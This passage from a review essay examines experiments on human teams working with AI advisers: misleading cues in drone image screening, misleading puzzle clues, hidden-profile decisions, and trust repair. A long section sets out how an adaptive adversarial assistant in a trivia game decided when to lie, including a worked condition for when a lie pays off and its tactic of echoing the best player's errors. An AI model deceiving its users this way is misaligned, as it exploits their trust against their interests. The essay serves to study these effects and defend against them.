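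The result for the slow cue is impossible if every operator answered and all votes counted equally. For every possible eight-person team to have a correct majority, no more than three of the 17 operators can be wrong on any trial, so average accuracy would have to be at least 14 out of 17, or 82%. Missed answers might explain part of the gap if the researchers counted them as individual errors but left them out of the team votes.

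The more important difference is that Baker and colleagues weighted these votes by response time, giving faster answers more influence. For example, if weights are on a scale from 1 for the fastest answer in the data (0.4 seconds) to 0 for the slowest (2.4 seconds), an answer after 0.8 seconds has a weight of 0.8 and one after 2 seconds has a weight of 0.2. Three people who answer correctly after 0.8 seconds would then outvote five who answer wrongly after 2 seconds, by 2.4 to 1.0.

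When the cue is slow, this weighting gives the most weight to people who haven't seen it. Anyone who answers within 0.9 seconds does so before the AI's verdict appears, so a wrong verdict can't have misled them. The perfect score may therefore have come from these people rather than from a team that recovered from the wrong cue. The researchers could check this by recalculating the votes with equal weights, or by reporting separately the people who answered before the colour appeared. If the early answers do explain the result, the useful safeguard is the familiar one of recording people's own judgement before the AI gives its verdict.

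With the fast cue, every answer came after the colour appeared, so speed can't identify people who hadn't seen it. The weighting seems to have helped anyway, perhaps because operators answered faster when they saw the object clearly. Poli and colleagues also found that faster answers were more accurate. This fits poorly with the claim that the fast AI caused reflexive compliance. If people had followed the wrong frame by reflex, the wrong answers should have been the quick ones, and giving quick answers more weight should have made the team worse. Equal votes could reach 74.1% without any help from speed only if the errors fell in an unusual pattern, such as a slim majority answering correctly on most trials and nearly everyone answering wrongly on the rest.

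In *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making*, Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues (2021) designed systems for military-style tasks that can give a team decision as soon as the quickest member has voted. The decision improves as more votes arrive. Such a system would be vulnerable if a misleading cue made people answer faster, so a designer should separately check how speed relates to accuracy on wrong-cue trials.

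### What else differed between the cues

The fast and slow AIs also differed in accuracy, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of speed. Operators who noticed that the fast AI was wrong more often had more reason to ignore it. Since they still did worse against its errors, the effect of speed could be larger than it appears. But the difference may also have arisen because the two sets of wrong cues fell on objects of different difficulty. The observed difference between the conditions is 11 points, and its standard error would be about 6 points if average accuracy varied from one wrong-cue trial to another with a standard deviation of 20 points. A cleaner experiment would test fast and slow versions of both the 78% and the 90% accurate AI, and would rotate the wrong cues among the objects.

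The perfect score is also less impressive because only 15 trials had wrong slow cues. A team that fails on 18% of such trials still has about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right. Adding more teams from the same operators doesn't help, because they all face the same 15 trials.

The timing study also does not seem to be an independent replication. The two studies probably used the same participants, because the number of participants and their ages match and both papers cite the same ethics approval. The timing paper's procedure still describes low- and high-workload blocks, although every block was dim, so the researchers may have reused some text from the first paper. If the participants were the same, anything unusual about them would affect both sets of results, and some may have been more practised at the task the second time.

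The 42.6% in the first study and the 74.1% in the second are both for cues that appeared immediately in dim light, but the first comes from equal votes and the second from votes weighted by speed. The difference therefore also can't be taken as evidence that the teams improved. The average individual result differed by only about seven points between the studies.

### A second attempt with EEG

The timing study improved the EEG method in some ways. The researchers left out the electrodes at the front of the head to reduce interference from the eyes and facial muscles, and they tested the classifiers only on trials that hadn't been used to train them. They trained the new classifiers on how the signals at 16 electrodes varied together, using only trials that the operator had answered correctly. Combining the classifiers' votes with the operators' answers raised the accuracy of eight-person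 teams with the fast AI by 7.6 points, to 81.7%. With the slow AI, four-person teams gained 6.9 points.

These gains are better evidence for a signal about the object itself. The classifiers were trained mostly on trials where a red frame correctly marked a target, so one that had learned only the colour would have repeated the AI's mistakes on wrong-cue trials. But 7.6 points equals two or three of the 33 wrong fast cues. The program also chose among three phases of the session and several limits on response time for each operator. If it based those choices on the trials later used to test the classifier, the gains would be overstated.

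Baker and colleagues say that the program adapted to two kinds of failure, because it selected answers given in less than 0.8 seconds for the fast AI and allowed more than 1.2 seconds for the slow one. But operators who wait for a late cue will answer later, so this choice needn't reveal anything about their brains. The recordings ended 0.8 seconds after the frame appeared. If the slow AI's delay also began with the frame, its colour came at least a tenth of a second after the recording had stopped, so the EEG can't contain any conflict the colour caused. With the fast AI, an operator who answered within 0.8 seconds pressed the button during the recording, so her EEG would include the press as well as what came before the decision.

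### What only a live team could show

The researchers defend calculated teams on the ground that remote operators often don't interact, which is reasonable for some settings. Several analysts might watch the same video in different places and send their answers to software that combines them. Each drone trial allows two and a half seconds, which is too short for a discussion. Keeping people apart can also be a deliberate choice. *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (2017), from the Essex programme, says that groups who talk freely sometimes decide worse than their best member, especially under time pressure.

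Yet even a team whose members never talk may behave differently from a calculated one. An operator who knows that seven others will vote might look less carefully, or be more willing to contradict the AI because a mistake would do less harm. If the software showed her the team's decisions, she might learn to follow those instead of the AI. None of the 17 operators had teammates, so these effects can't be measured from their answers.

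Team members who talk to each other would respond to how sure each speaker sounded, which may differ from the rating she would give in private. Over several trials, they might also learn who tends to be right when the AI is wrong, and so rely on the best individual, whom the calculations could identify only afterwards.

The EEG safeguard also needs a live test. In the first study, Baker and colleagues suggest that a system could warn a team to "think again" when its members agree but their brain activity indicates conflict, and they name a real-time trial as the next step. Such a trial would show how often the warning appears when the team is already right. Most decisions in the task were correct, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce many needless warnings. Because the warning would itself come from an AI, operators might also trust it too much or learn to ignore it.

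## Groups that talk while the AI misleads them

Unlike the drone operators, members of an interacting team can change one another's minds, which could make the team much better or much worse at rejecting a wrong AI, depending on who tends to win the argument. Suppose three people, each working alone, would independently follow a wrong AI half the time. In a vote, a majority of them would also follow it half the time. If anyone who spots the error always convinces the rest, the team follows the AI only when all three would have followed it alone, which is 12.5% of the time. If anyone who believes the AI always convinces the rest, the team follows it 87.5% of the time.

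### Misleading clues in a puzzle

In the second study by Riedl and colleagues, 69 people in 20 teams of three or four had 40 minutes to solve a puzzle over a video call. They looked at treasure chests full of gems and had to work out the rule behind each of five curses. A chest had the octopus curse, for example, if none of its gems touched.

An AI called the Puzzle Master joined each call as a black screen with a name on it and played a recorded clue every five to seven minutes. Half of the teams heard helpful clues, for example that the octopus rule involved the separation between the gems. The other half heard unhelpful clues, for example that the rule involved the gems' sizes, which were irrelevant. Within each half, some teams heard a professional voice actor and the others heard text-to-speech software, so there were four conditions with five teams each. The experimenter introduced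 the AI as a source of helpful information and didn't tell the teams that the quality of the clues varied.

The researchers measured the AI's influence by tracking the teams' vocabulary. Nothing in the puzzle had an agreed name, so a team might say "swords" for a curse that the recording called the "duel", or "diamonds" for the gems. But a team that starts saying "gem" after a clue might have done so anyway, because people who work together tend to settle on the same words. To account for this, the researchers used *difference-in-differences*: they measured how much more a team used the AI's word for something after the AI mentioned it, then subtracted the change over the same minutes for things the AI hadn't mentioned. For example, if the AI's word for the octopus curse rises from 40% to 60% of a team's references after the octopus clue, while its words for the other curses rise from 50%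 to 55%, the estimated effect of the clue is 20 − 5, or 15 points. This estimate is fair only if use of all the AI's words would have changed by the same amount without the clue.

*Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that teams were 1.5 times as likely to discuss something just after the AI mentioned it as at other times. This effect didn't differ significantly between helpful and unhelpful clues, or between the two voices. A misleading clue can therefore take up a team's time even if nobody believes it, because the members still have to assess it.

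Team 18, which had the unhelpful AI with the human voice, shows how this happened. For the first 15 minutes, its three members called the gems "diamonds". The first clue was about a curse they hadn't discussed yet. They turned to that curse and couldn't see the pattern the clue described, but they still said "gem" from then on. The second clue contradicted a pattern they had begun to find. One member suggested that the clues were meant to throw them off, and another replied, "we have to trust the Puzzle Master". The team ran out of time.

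The suspicious member was right, but a single sentence from a teammate was enough to counter the warning. The reply was understandable, because the host of a puzzle normally knows the answers and has no reason to lie. Riedl and colleagues acknowledge that the name "Puzzle Master" may have suggested authority. A team might be quicker to distrust an assistant with a humbler title.

### Which words the teams adopted

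Riedl and colleagues conclude that teams resisted the unhelpful AI's words for the curses, where its errors were easy to see, but picked up its words for peripheral things. Their estimates support this only in part. Adding up the coefficients of their regression gives these changes in how often teams used the AI's words for the curses after a clue:

| | Helpful clues | Unhelpful clues |
|---|---|---|
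| Human voice | +15 points | +11 points |
| Robotic voice | +6 points | −1 point |

Only the teams with the unhelpful robotic voice ignored the AI's words altogether. Teams with the unhelpful human voice adopted them almost as much as teams with the helpful human voice, and the 4-point difference is smaller than its standard error of 6 points. The 7-point difference between the two robotic voices isn't significant either. So there is no clear evidence that teams resisted an unhelpful AI's words more than those of a helpful AI with the same voice, and the voice seems to have mattered more than whether the AI was helpful.

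The result for peripheral words comes from a single word, "gem". The researchers tracked both gems and symbols as peripheral items, but the AI never mentioned the symbols. After a clue, teams with an unhelpful AI used "gem" 11 points more, with a standard error of roughly 6 points, and teams with a helpful AI used it 16 points less. The paper's 27-point effect is the difference between these changes. The researchers suggest that teams were too busy scrutinising a misleading clue to notice the minor words in it. That could explain the increase with the unhelpful AI, but not the decrease with the helpful one.

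Vocabulary is also a poor guide to belief. Team 19 trusted its helpful AI but kept saying "heartbreak" for the curse that the AI called "quadruple bypass". Team 18 started calling a diamond a "gem" while doubting the clues, and the new word did the team no harm. The vocabulary does show that an AI can affect a conversation even when people don't accept it as a colleague. Of the 69 participants, 77% disagreed that the AI was part of their team and 93% disagreed that it was a leader. They also rated the unhelpful AI much less trustworthy than the helpful one. A researcher who relied on these ratings would have underestimated the AI's influence on what the teams discussed.

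People can also keep using an AI's words after they stop working with it. In their other study, Riedl and colleagues had 97 people answer customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to be either warm or formal. Each participant then talked about the work with an interviewer. Each time participants spoke, they used an average of 3.00 words that their own version of the chatbot had used and 2.79 that the other version had used. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about one extra word for every five times they spoke.

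### Did a bad AI unite the team?

Riedl and colleagues also argue that the unhelpful AI made teams more cohesive if it sounded like a robot and less cohesive if it sounded human. They base this on how often people used pronouns such as "we", which they take as a sign of mutual understanding. Teams with the unhelpful AI used an average of 297 pronouns when it sounded robotic and 223 when it sounded human. Teams with a helpful AI were in between, at 269 for the robotic voice and 281 for the human one. The researchers suggest that people could easily treat the robotic voice as an outsider and unite against it, but found a human-sounding voice harder to exclude.

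Zvelebilova and colleagues acknowledge that five teams per condition are too few to test this. The figures are also counts, so they depend on how much each team talked. If three teams used 280 pronouns each and two quieter teams used 140 each, the average would be 224, almost exactly the figure for the unhelpful human voice. Dividing each count by the number of words the team spoke would correct for this. The researchers also counted third-person pronouns, and a "they" or an "it" might refer to the gems or the AI.

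A questionnaire about whether the team had a shared strategy seems to point the same way. Members agreed with one another most in the teams with the unhelpful robotic voice and least in those with the unhelpful human voice. The paper reports this as *F*(3,65) = 5.5, *p* = 0.041, but an *F* of 5.5 with those degrees of freedom gives a *p* value of about 0.002. Counting the 20 teams instead of the 69 people would give about 0.009, which doesn't match either. At least one of the reported numbers must be wrong, so the result needs a reanalysis before anyone relies on it. Across the 20 teams, the correlation between agreement and pronoun use was not significant (*p* = 0.115).

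The bigger gap is that Riedl and colleagues don't report how many curses the teams in each condition solved. They say only that the puzzle is hard and most teams don't finish it. The experiment therefore has no follow rate, and it can't show whether talking protected the teams from false clues. Some of the unhelpful clues just repeated the instructions, so they weren't false. The transcripts could still provide an answer if someone recorded, for each false clue, whether the team adopted, tested or rejected the rule, and who persuaded whom.

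### Groups compared with individuals

Testing whether groups resist wrong advice better than individuals do requires giving both the same task and the same AI. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) did this with predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend. Groups were fairer than individuals by one standard, equal accuracy across different groups of defendants. Groups were also willing to give the AI more credit when their decisions were correct.

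*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as evidence that groups can rely too much on AI, and the study doesn't suggest that discussion fixes this. Giving the AI credit for good decisions could make over-reliance worse over time, since a group that credits the AI for its successes has less reason to question the next recommendation. The study is also an early one, done when few people had much experience working with AI.

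### When each member knows something different

Discussion ought to be most useful when members have different information. Psychologists study this with a *hidden profile*, a task in which the best option looks poor to each member until they pool their information. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, asked 215 students in 81 teams to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each student memorised six facts about every candidate, four that everybody knew and two that only that student knew.

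| Candidate | What each member knew | All the facts together |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma (the best) | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |
| Each of the other three | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

In 25 of the teams, three people decided without an AI. Another 28 teams had three people and a chatbot called Alex, based on GPT-3.5, which had all 40 facts and correctly recommended Gamma. In the last 28 teams, Alex replaced the third person and had only the facts that person would have had, so it recommended one of the wrong candidates. The researchers told the teams that Alex had relevant information, but not how much. They describe the two versions of Alex as differing in knowledge, but the versions also differed in whether their recommendation was right. The wrong recommendation was an unusual misleading cue because Alex also had two favorable facts about Gamma that neither teammate had, so a team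 could reject its advice and still use its facts.

Teams chose Gamma, the right candidate, 68% of the time with the fully informed AI, 29% with the partly informed one and 28% with no AI. Guessing would give 25%. Nine of 22 teams (41%) followed Alex when it recommended a wrong candidate, and 19 of 24 (79%) did when it recommended Gamma. Those rates leave out a few teams. Of all 28 teams with the fully informed AI, 68% took its advice. The teams were therefore fairly selective, rejecting wrong advice more than half the time, but they also rejected right advice between a fifth and a third of the time. Because nobody used Alex without a team, their selectiveness may not have come from talking.

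Some of the 41% who followed the wrong advice might have chosen the same candidate without it. Without an AI, 72% of teams chose one of the three wrong candidates, so about 24% would have matched any particular wrong recommendation by coincidence. Accuracy was no lower with the wrong AI than with no AI, but the advice could still have done harm, because accuracy had little room to fall and, with so few teams, the true difference could be as large as 24 points in either direction. In the teams without an AI, the third member was a person who had the same facts as Alex and would probably have favoured a wrong candidate too. Comparing a wrong AI with a colleague who is likely to be wrong is weak evidence on whether no advice would have been better.

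Each student named a favourite candidate before talking to the others, and these initial choices give a better idea of what discussion achieved. The reported test statistics imply that in 11 of the 28 teams with the wrong AI, at least one of the two people already favoured Gamma. Eight of those 11 teams chose Gamma, and none of the other 17 did. In the teams with no AI, six of the 11 with a Gamma supporter chose Gamma, compared with one of the 14 that had none.

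Someone who was right from the start could often persuade their team even when the AI was wrong, though in those teams they had only one other human to convince. Discussion almost never led a team to the right answer if nobody had favoured it beforehand, even though its members together had all the facts they needed. If a misleading cue has fooled everyone on a team, the team probably can't rely on discussion to correct the mistake.

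Teams with the wrong AI brought up 58% of the facts that only one member had, compared with 39% in teams without an AI, so a lack of discussion doesn't explain their result. They also questioned Alex's answers more than teams with the fully informed version did. Zercher and colleagues suggest that people distrusted facts that no one else in the team could confirm, and so gave little weight to what only Alex knew. If so, distrust had a drawback as a safeguard here, because it led teams to discount true information along with the bad recommendation.

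When Alex had all the facts, each one was familiar to at least one team member. Of the 22 teams that got its full list, 18 chose Gamma, compared with one of the six that didn't. The teams decided what to ask for, so the more careful ones may have asked for more. Still, the gap suggests that facts the teams could check persuaded them more than the recommendation did.

The AI that gave the right advice also had more facts, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A follow-up could give Alex all 40 facts and have it recommend a wrong candidate. The team would then have everything it needed to catch the error, and the researchers could see whether the team checked. Each team also made only one decision, so it had no chance to learn from Alex's mistakes as the trivia teams could.

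### Second opinions

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested whether a second opinion helps people who use AI advice, even without a discussion. Online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They all saw an AI's verdict on each review, and some also saw another worker's. In the first experiment, with 428 people, those who always saw a second opinion followed wrong AI advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. Their accuracy didn't change significantly, although they took longer and felt more confident when they were right. A second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

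The researchers traced the problem to second opinions that contradicted the AI when it was right. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, the other worker is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The worker correctly contradicts a wrong AI on 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%, of reviews, but wrongly contradicts a right one on 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. If $a$ is the AI's accuracy and $p$ is the worker's, most objections are mistaken when

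$$a(1-p) > (1-a)\,p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a > p$$

When the second adviser is less accurate than the AI, most of its objections will be to good advice. Those objections can still be useful, but only if the person deciding can tell which are sound.

In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed the AI's wrong advice less often than similar participants without that option, and they didn't reject its correct advice more often. This happened only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. People who ask may also be more careful to begin with, and matching them with similar participants might not fully correct for that.

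In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of AIs. Small panels improved accuracy compared with a single AI, but larger ones brought no gains. People relied too much on panels that largely agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging when to rely on the advice. One dissenter may therefore be about the right amount of disagreement, but there will be no dissenter if all the AIs make the same error.

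### Appointing someone to disagree

If nobody objects, a team can appoint a *devil's advocate* to argue against the prevailing view. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang et al., 2024) gives this role to a language model. Lee and colleagues propose a chatbot that can also pass on real objections. A member who is reluctant to disagree openly sends it a private message, which it rewords and posts to the group as its own view. If it receives no such message, it makes up a counterargument. It posts once after about every eight group messages. The proposal doesn't test the system on groups.

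Such a system might have helped the suspicious member of Team 18, who could have repeated the warning without confronting a teammate. But it would have hidden the most important fact about the warning, that a person had noticed a problem, because the group can't tell whether the chatbot is passing on a colleague's observation or making up a scheduled argument. If teams distrust AI-provided facts that they can't confirm, as Zercher and colleagues suggest, they might even take the objection less seriously coming from the chatbot. Lee and colleagues also warn that amplifying minority opinions without checking them could introduce new biases.

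An advocate that objects to everything will mostly object to good advice. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and there are two options. If the advocate lowers the team's follow rate on wrong advice from 60% to 40%, it prevents an error in 2% of all decisions. But if it also makes the team reject right advice more often, the benefit disappears once that increase reaches

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 20 \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

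An advocate that spoke up only after a member privately expressed doubt could avoid much of this loss of good advice, if people doubt wrong advice more often than right advice. A researcher could test whether they do by planting errors in some of the AI's recommendations and comparing how often members privately objected to the right and wrong ones.

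## An AI assistant that chooses when to lie

In the puzzle experiment, the misleading clues came on a fixed schedule, whatever the team thought of the AI. In the trivia game of Musaffar and colleagues, an adaptive adversary chose when to lie based on how the team had done so far. The game therefore tests whether people can learn whom to trust when the AI takes that learning into account.

### Twenty-five rounds of trivia

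The players were 75 university students in 25 teams of three. In each round, a team chose an easy, medium or hard question with four options. Each member answered alone and then saw the AI's answer. The members then discussed the question in a text chat without the AI and divided their influence points. The AI was right 75% of the time in the first ten rounds, and the attack took place over the other fifteen.

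A chat from the fourth round of one game, before any attack, shows that the AI's answer can sway players without an explanation. Two players had chosen Berkshire and one Hertfordshire, and the AI also said Hertfordshire. One of the Berkshire players switched "only because AI" said so, and the other leaned the same way. The Hertfordshire player's self-reported confidence rose from 2 out of 7 before the chat to 4 after it.

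In its later lies, the assistant took advantage of this effect by repeating the best player's mistakes. Each wrong answer then seemed to have support from two independent sources, including the player the team had most reason to believe.

The team's score for a round was

$$\text{Score} = \mathbf{1}^\top A p$$

The matrix $A$ has a row for each of the three players and a column for each player and the AI. Each row shows how one player divided her points, which add up to 1. The vector $p$ contains a 1 for each player or AI that was right and a 0 for the others, and multiplying by $\mathbf{1}^\top$ adds up the three rows. The score is therefore the total number of points given to those that were right, from 0 to 3.

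Suppose each player gives the AI 0.4 and each of the three humans, including herself, 0.2. Two humans are right and the AI is wrong. Each player has put 0.4 on people who were right, so the team scores 3 × 0.4, or 1.2. If the players had ignored the AI and given each human a third of their points, the team would have scored 2.0. If the AI had told the truth, the score would have been 2.4.

The team never has to agree on one answer, so the game has no follow rate. The points are also an imperfect measure of trust, because a player who wants the highest expected score should give them all to whoever is most likely to be right, even if she trusts the others nearly as much.

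### When a lie is worth the trust it costs

The attacker consists of a model that predicts how players will divide their points and a planner that uses those predictions to compare lying with telling the truth. Musaffar and colleagues tried two models. The psychological one adapts an earlier theory of how one person comes to trust a robot. Before scaling everyone's shares to add up to 1, it puts average trust in a teammate at

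$$\frac{1 + w_s n_s}{2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f}$$

where $n_s$ and $n_f$ are the teammate's past successes and failures, and $w_s$ and $w_f$ are how strongly people react to each. The other model is a small neural network that learned from earlier games how players divide their points, mostly from how accurate everyone had been in the last five rounds.

A lie lowers the team's score now, but it also lowers trust, which makes later lies less effective. Let $s$ be the AI's share of the points and $h$ the fraction of the remaining points that go to people who are right. The score is $3[s + (1-s)h]$ if the AI tells the truth and $3(1-s)h$ if it lies, so a lie costs the team $3s$ points, however many of the humans are right. Suppose that lying instead of telling the truth lowers the AI's share by $\delta$ in each of the $r$ rounds that remain, and that the AI will lie in all of them. The lost share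 goes back to the humans, which gives the team $3\delta h$ extra points per round. The lie is worthwhile for the attacker if

$$s > r\,\delta\,h$$

When the AI share is 0.4, humans are right 45% of the time and each lie causes a loss of 0.1, lying is worthwhile only when eight or fewer rounds remain. If the loss per lie is 0.05, lying is worthwhile in all fifteen rounds.

This is much simpler than the researchers' planner, but it helps explain how the assistant behaved. An adaptive adversary doesn't need to be subtle if the game is short. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, report that the assistant attacked in 260 of the 375 later rounds (69%) and lied more towards the end, when it had less to lose from distrust.

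### Scores and trust under attack

The attacker significantly lowered the average score per round in the 13 teams where it used the learned model (*p* < 0.01). Scores also fell in the 12 teams where it used the psychological model, but not significantly (*p* = 0.12). The psychological attacker may still have harmed its teams, because an experiment with 12 teams has an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the teams' score changes, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller drop.

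The learned attacker also did significantly more damage than the psychological one (*p* < 0.05). Musaffar and colleagues attribute this to it better predicting how people would divide their points. But the planners also had different goals. The learned attacker minimised the team's score, while the psychological one maximised the loss compared with having no AI and had an extra penalty tied to its ratio of right to wrong answers. The psychological attacker also planned to the end of the game, whereas the learned one planned five rounds ahead.

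The researchers' later description of the models makes the explanation even less certain. In the April 2025 revision of their paper, the psychological model predicted people's allocations less accurately than assuming equal shares. But in the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, they write that the psychological model "does not lag too far behind" the learned model. If the two models predict about equally well, the planners' different goals become a more likely reason for the difference in damage.

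Players learned to distrust the AI. Under the learned attacker, they gave steadily fewer points to the option the AI chose (*p* < 0.001 for the trend), while the decline under the psychological attacker was weak. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late to prevent serious harm. Players also gave the AI more points on harder questions, where they were less able to check its answers. These made up about half of the questions the teams chose.

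Players didn't learn which human to trust. The points placed on the best and worst players' answers showed only weak trends. The researchers suggest that the AI may have damaged the best player's standing by agreeing with that player when both were wrong, or that the players were too similar to tell apart.

The second explanation is quite plausible in such a short game. Suppose one player is right on 50% of questions and another on 35%. The better player has more right answers only 68% of the time after ten rounds, and about 83% of the time after 25. The AI's drop from 75% to about 31% was much easier to notice. Feedback can expose a very bad adviser fairly quickly, but the team needs much longer to learn which colleague to follow instead.

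### How much harm came from the lies

No team kept an honest AI throughout, so fatigue or practice could also have changed the scores. The researchers report accuracy by difficulty for 375 questions, the number that 15 teams would answer over 25 rounds. Accuracy averages 42% in the first ten rounds and 45% in the last fifteen. If these figures describe the humans' own answers, as they seem to, the scores didn't fall because people were getting worse at trivia.

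The bigger problem is that the attack also took away a very good adviser. Suppose the players are right 42% of the time throughout and always give each human and the AI a quarter of their points. Their average score would be as follows:

| AI adviser | Average score |
|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time | 1.51 |
| None | 1.26 |
| Right 31% of the time | 1.18 |

The score falls by 0.33, or 22%. Three quarters of that drop comes from losing the AI's help, and only the remaining 0.08 points put the team below what it would score with no AI. The timing of the lies makes no difference because these imaginary players never change their allocations.

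The experiment therefore shows that an AI can damage a team by becoming adversarial, but not how much choosing when to lie adds to the damage. The researchers could test this by running teams with an assistant that lies in a randomly chosen 69% of the later rounds. If the adaptive attacker did no more damage than this assistant, the simplest explanation would be that the AI harmed teams by being wrong most of the time, regardless of when it lied.

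The researchers could also use the recorded games to separate the harm done by the AI from the loss of its help, without recruiting new players. For each round, they could remove the AI's share of the points, divide it among the humans in proportion to what each had already received, and recalculate the score. This wouldn't be a perfect substitute for a team that never saw the AI, because the AI's answer may have affected how players judged one another, but it would show whether a team under attack did worse than it would have by ignoring the AI's points.

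The game also makes lies unusually easy to detect because everyone learns the right answer straight away. People in Jones and colleagues' study didn't, and they kept believing an assistant that was always wrong. But the attacker needs this feedback too, because it predicts trust from who has been right so far. Musaffar and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the attacker to tasks with quick, clear results.

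### Language models in the players' seats

The researchers also replayed the recorded games with four language models in place of the players who divided the points: GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All four came out before April 2025, so they are at least eighteen months old and several generations behind current models.

The models saw what each player and the AI had answered, the chat, and who had been right in earlier rounds. They didn't see the trivia questions, which they might have been able to answer from memory. Each model divided points among the humans and the AI in a game it wasn't playing in. The models didn't talk to one another, although the paper's title mentions "teams of LLMs".

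Over all 25 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the human teams, and the other three models scored slightly lower. All four models did significantly worse in the attacked rounds, even though they, unlike the human players, had been warned in their instructions that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose.

The two models that reason step by step before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had the largest drops. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that a small early error may grow as the reasoning continues, but they also note that these models started from higher scores. A model that correctly relied on the AI in the first ten rounds had a score that could fall further when the AI changed. Even a perfectly sensible judge would probably have scored lower in the later rounds, because the best available adviser had become the worst. A lower score alone is not enough evidence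 that a model was fooled.

A language model might be more useful as a supervisor than as a player. In the later analysis of the same games, Musaffar and colleagues found that some models could usually tell attacked stretches of play from honest ones, but they needed several rounds of evidence or extra training.

### Attacking trust in a good AI

An attacker can also harm people by making them distrust an AI that is usually right. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 225 online workers who identified birds with help from an image classifier that was 96% accurate. For each picture, the workers chose one of nine species, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer.

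The researchers altered five of the first 16 pictures so that the AI would name the wrong species. For some workers they chose the five at random, and for others they chose pictures that people usually found easy. The last ten pictures were of medium difficulty, and the AI was right on all of them.

Workers who had seen the AI fail on easy pictures then agreed with it less often than those who had seen it fail on random ones (*p* = 0.031). But timing explained only about 2% of the variation, and the drop in reported trust wasn't quite significant (*p* = 0.07). The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often workers switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. It made no clear difference whether the AI named a random wrong species or the one its model rated least similar to the bird in the picture.

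Lu and colleagues also designed an algorithm to choose when to attack, but they tested it only on simulated people. The trivia experiment used an adaptive attacker against real teams.

The two experiments suggest that people lose the most trust in an AI when it gets a question wrong and they are sure of the right answer. An attacker who wants people to abandon a good AI would therefore make it fail on easy questions, while one who wants to keep their trust would lie only on hard ones. The trivia attacker tracked only who had been right, not how hard the question was or how confident the players were, so an attacker that used this information could do more damage.

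The trivia assistant also never gave reasons for its answers. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) point out in *When AI Persuades* that an attacker can target the fluent explanations language models provide, since these affect how much people trust the answer. People might lose less trust in an AI after a lie with a good explanation than after the unexplained wrong answers in the trivia game.

### Winning trust back

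A team that discovers its AI misled it has to decide whether to use it again. Much of the research on this decision concerns unethical behaviour in general. In *Towards Ethical AI*, Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2022) had 40 teams, each with two people and an autonomous teammate, complete three missions in a simulated task. In each mission, the teammate did something ethical or unethical and then apologised or denied it.

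People had less trust in unethical teammates and in the team as a whole, and neither apologies nor denials effectively restored it. The teammate's ethics had no clear relation to the team's score, so a team that judged its AI only by results might have missed the problem.

*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* describes a related experiment in which two people worked with an AI that a researcher secretly played. Schelble and his co-authors report that trust in the AI had returned to its mission 1 level by mission 3. They measured trust after each mission, so the mission 1 level already reflected the AI's first action. A measurement before mission 1 would show whether trust had fully returned.

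In the scenarios of *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, people's trust in the AI didn't depend on which ethical principle it had violated, even though they judged some violations more unethical than others.

Lying may still be harder to excuse than other offences. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) asked people about written scenarios in which an AI teammate explained its actions. An explanation raised trust in an AI that had disobeyed an order but lowered trust in one that had lied. One reason may be that an explanation only helps if people believe it, and they have reason to doubt an AI they know has lied.

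A driving experiment described by Rocking Robots, a robotics news site, tested apologies for a lie. A robot assistant gave people false information and later answered in one of five ways when they asked why. None of the apologies fully restored trust, but the most successful was a plain "I'm sorry" that didn't admit to lying. People may have taken the false information for an honest mistake. If so, the apology worked because it hid the fact that the assistant had lied, which the team most needed to know.

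Trust is hard to repair after repeated mistakes, even honest ones. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) describes an experiment with 240 people in which a robot apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these fully repaired trust. The remaining distrust helps protect people if the robot keeps failing, but it is a drawback if the robot has improved.

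### Letting the AI back into the team

These experiments treat restored trust as a success, but it is a success only if the AI deserves that trust. An experiment on readmitting AIs to a team would need to include some that engineers had repaired and some that were still compromised, and the team could not know which were which. A good procedure would restore trust only in the repaired AIs.

Watching an AI for a while may not be enough to protect a team, because the AI can regain trust after an attack by answering correctly. How long that takes depends on how far back people look. Suppose an AI is right in eight of the first ten trivia rounds, then starts misleading the team and is right in only five of the next fifteen. With equal weight on successes and failures, the psychological trust formula gives it a score of 0.75 after round ten and 0.52 after round 25. It would then need 25 right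 answers in a row to get back to 0.75. If players judged it only on the last five rounds, they would no longer count any of the attack after five right answers in a row.

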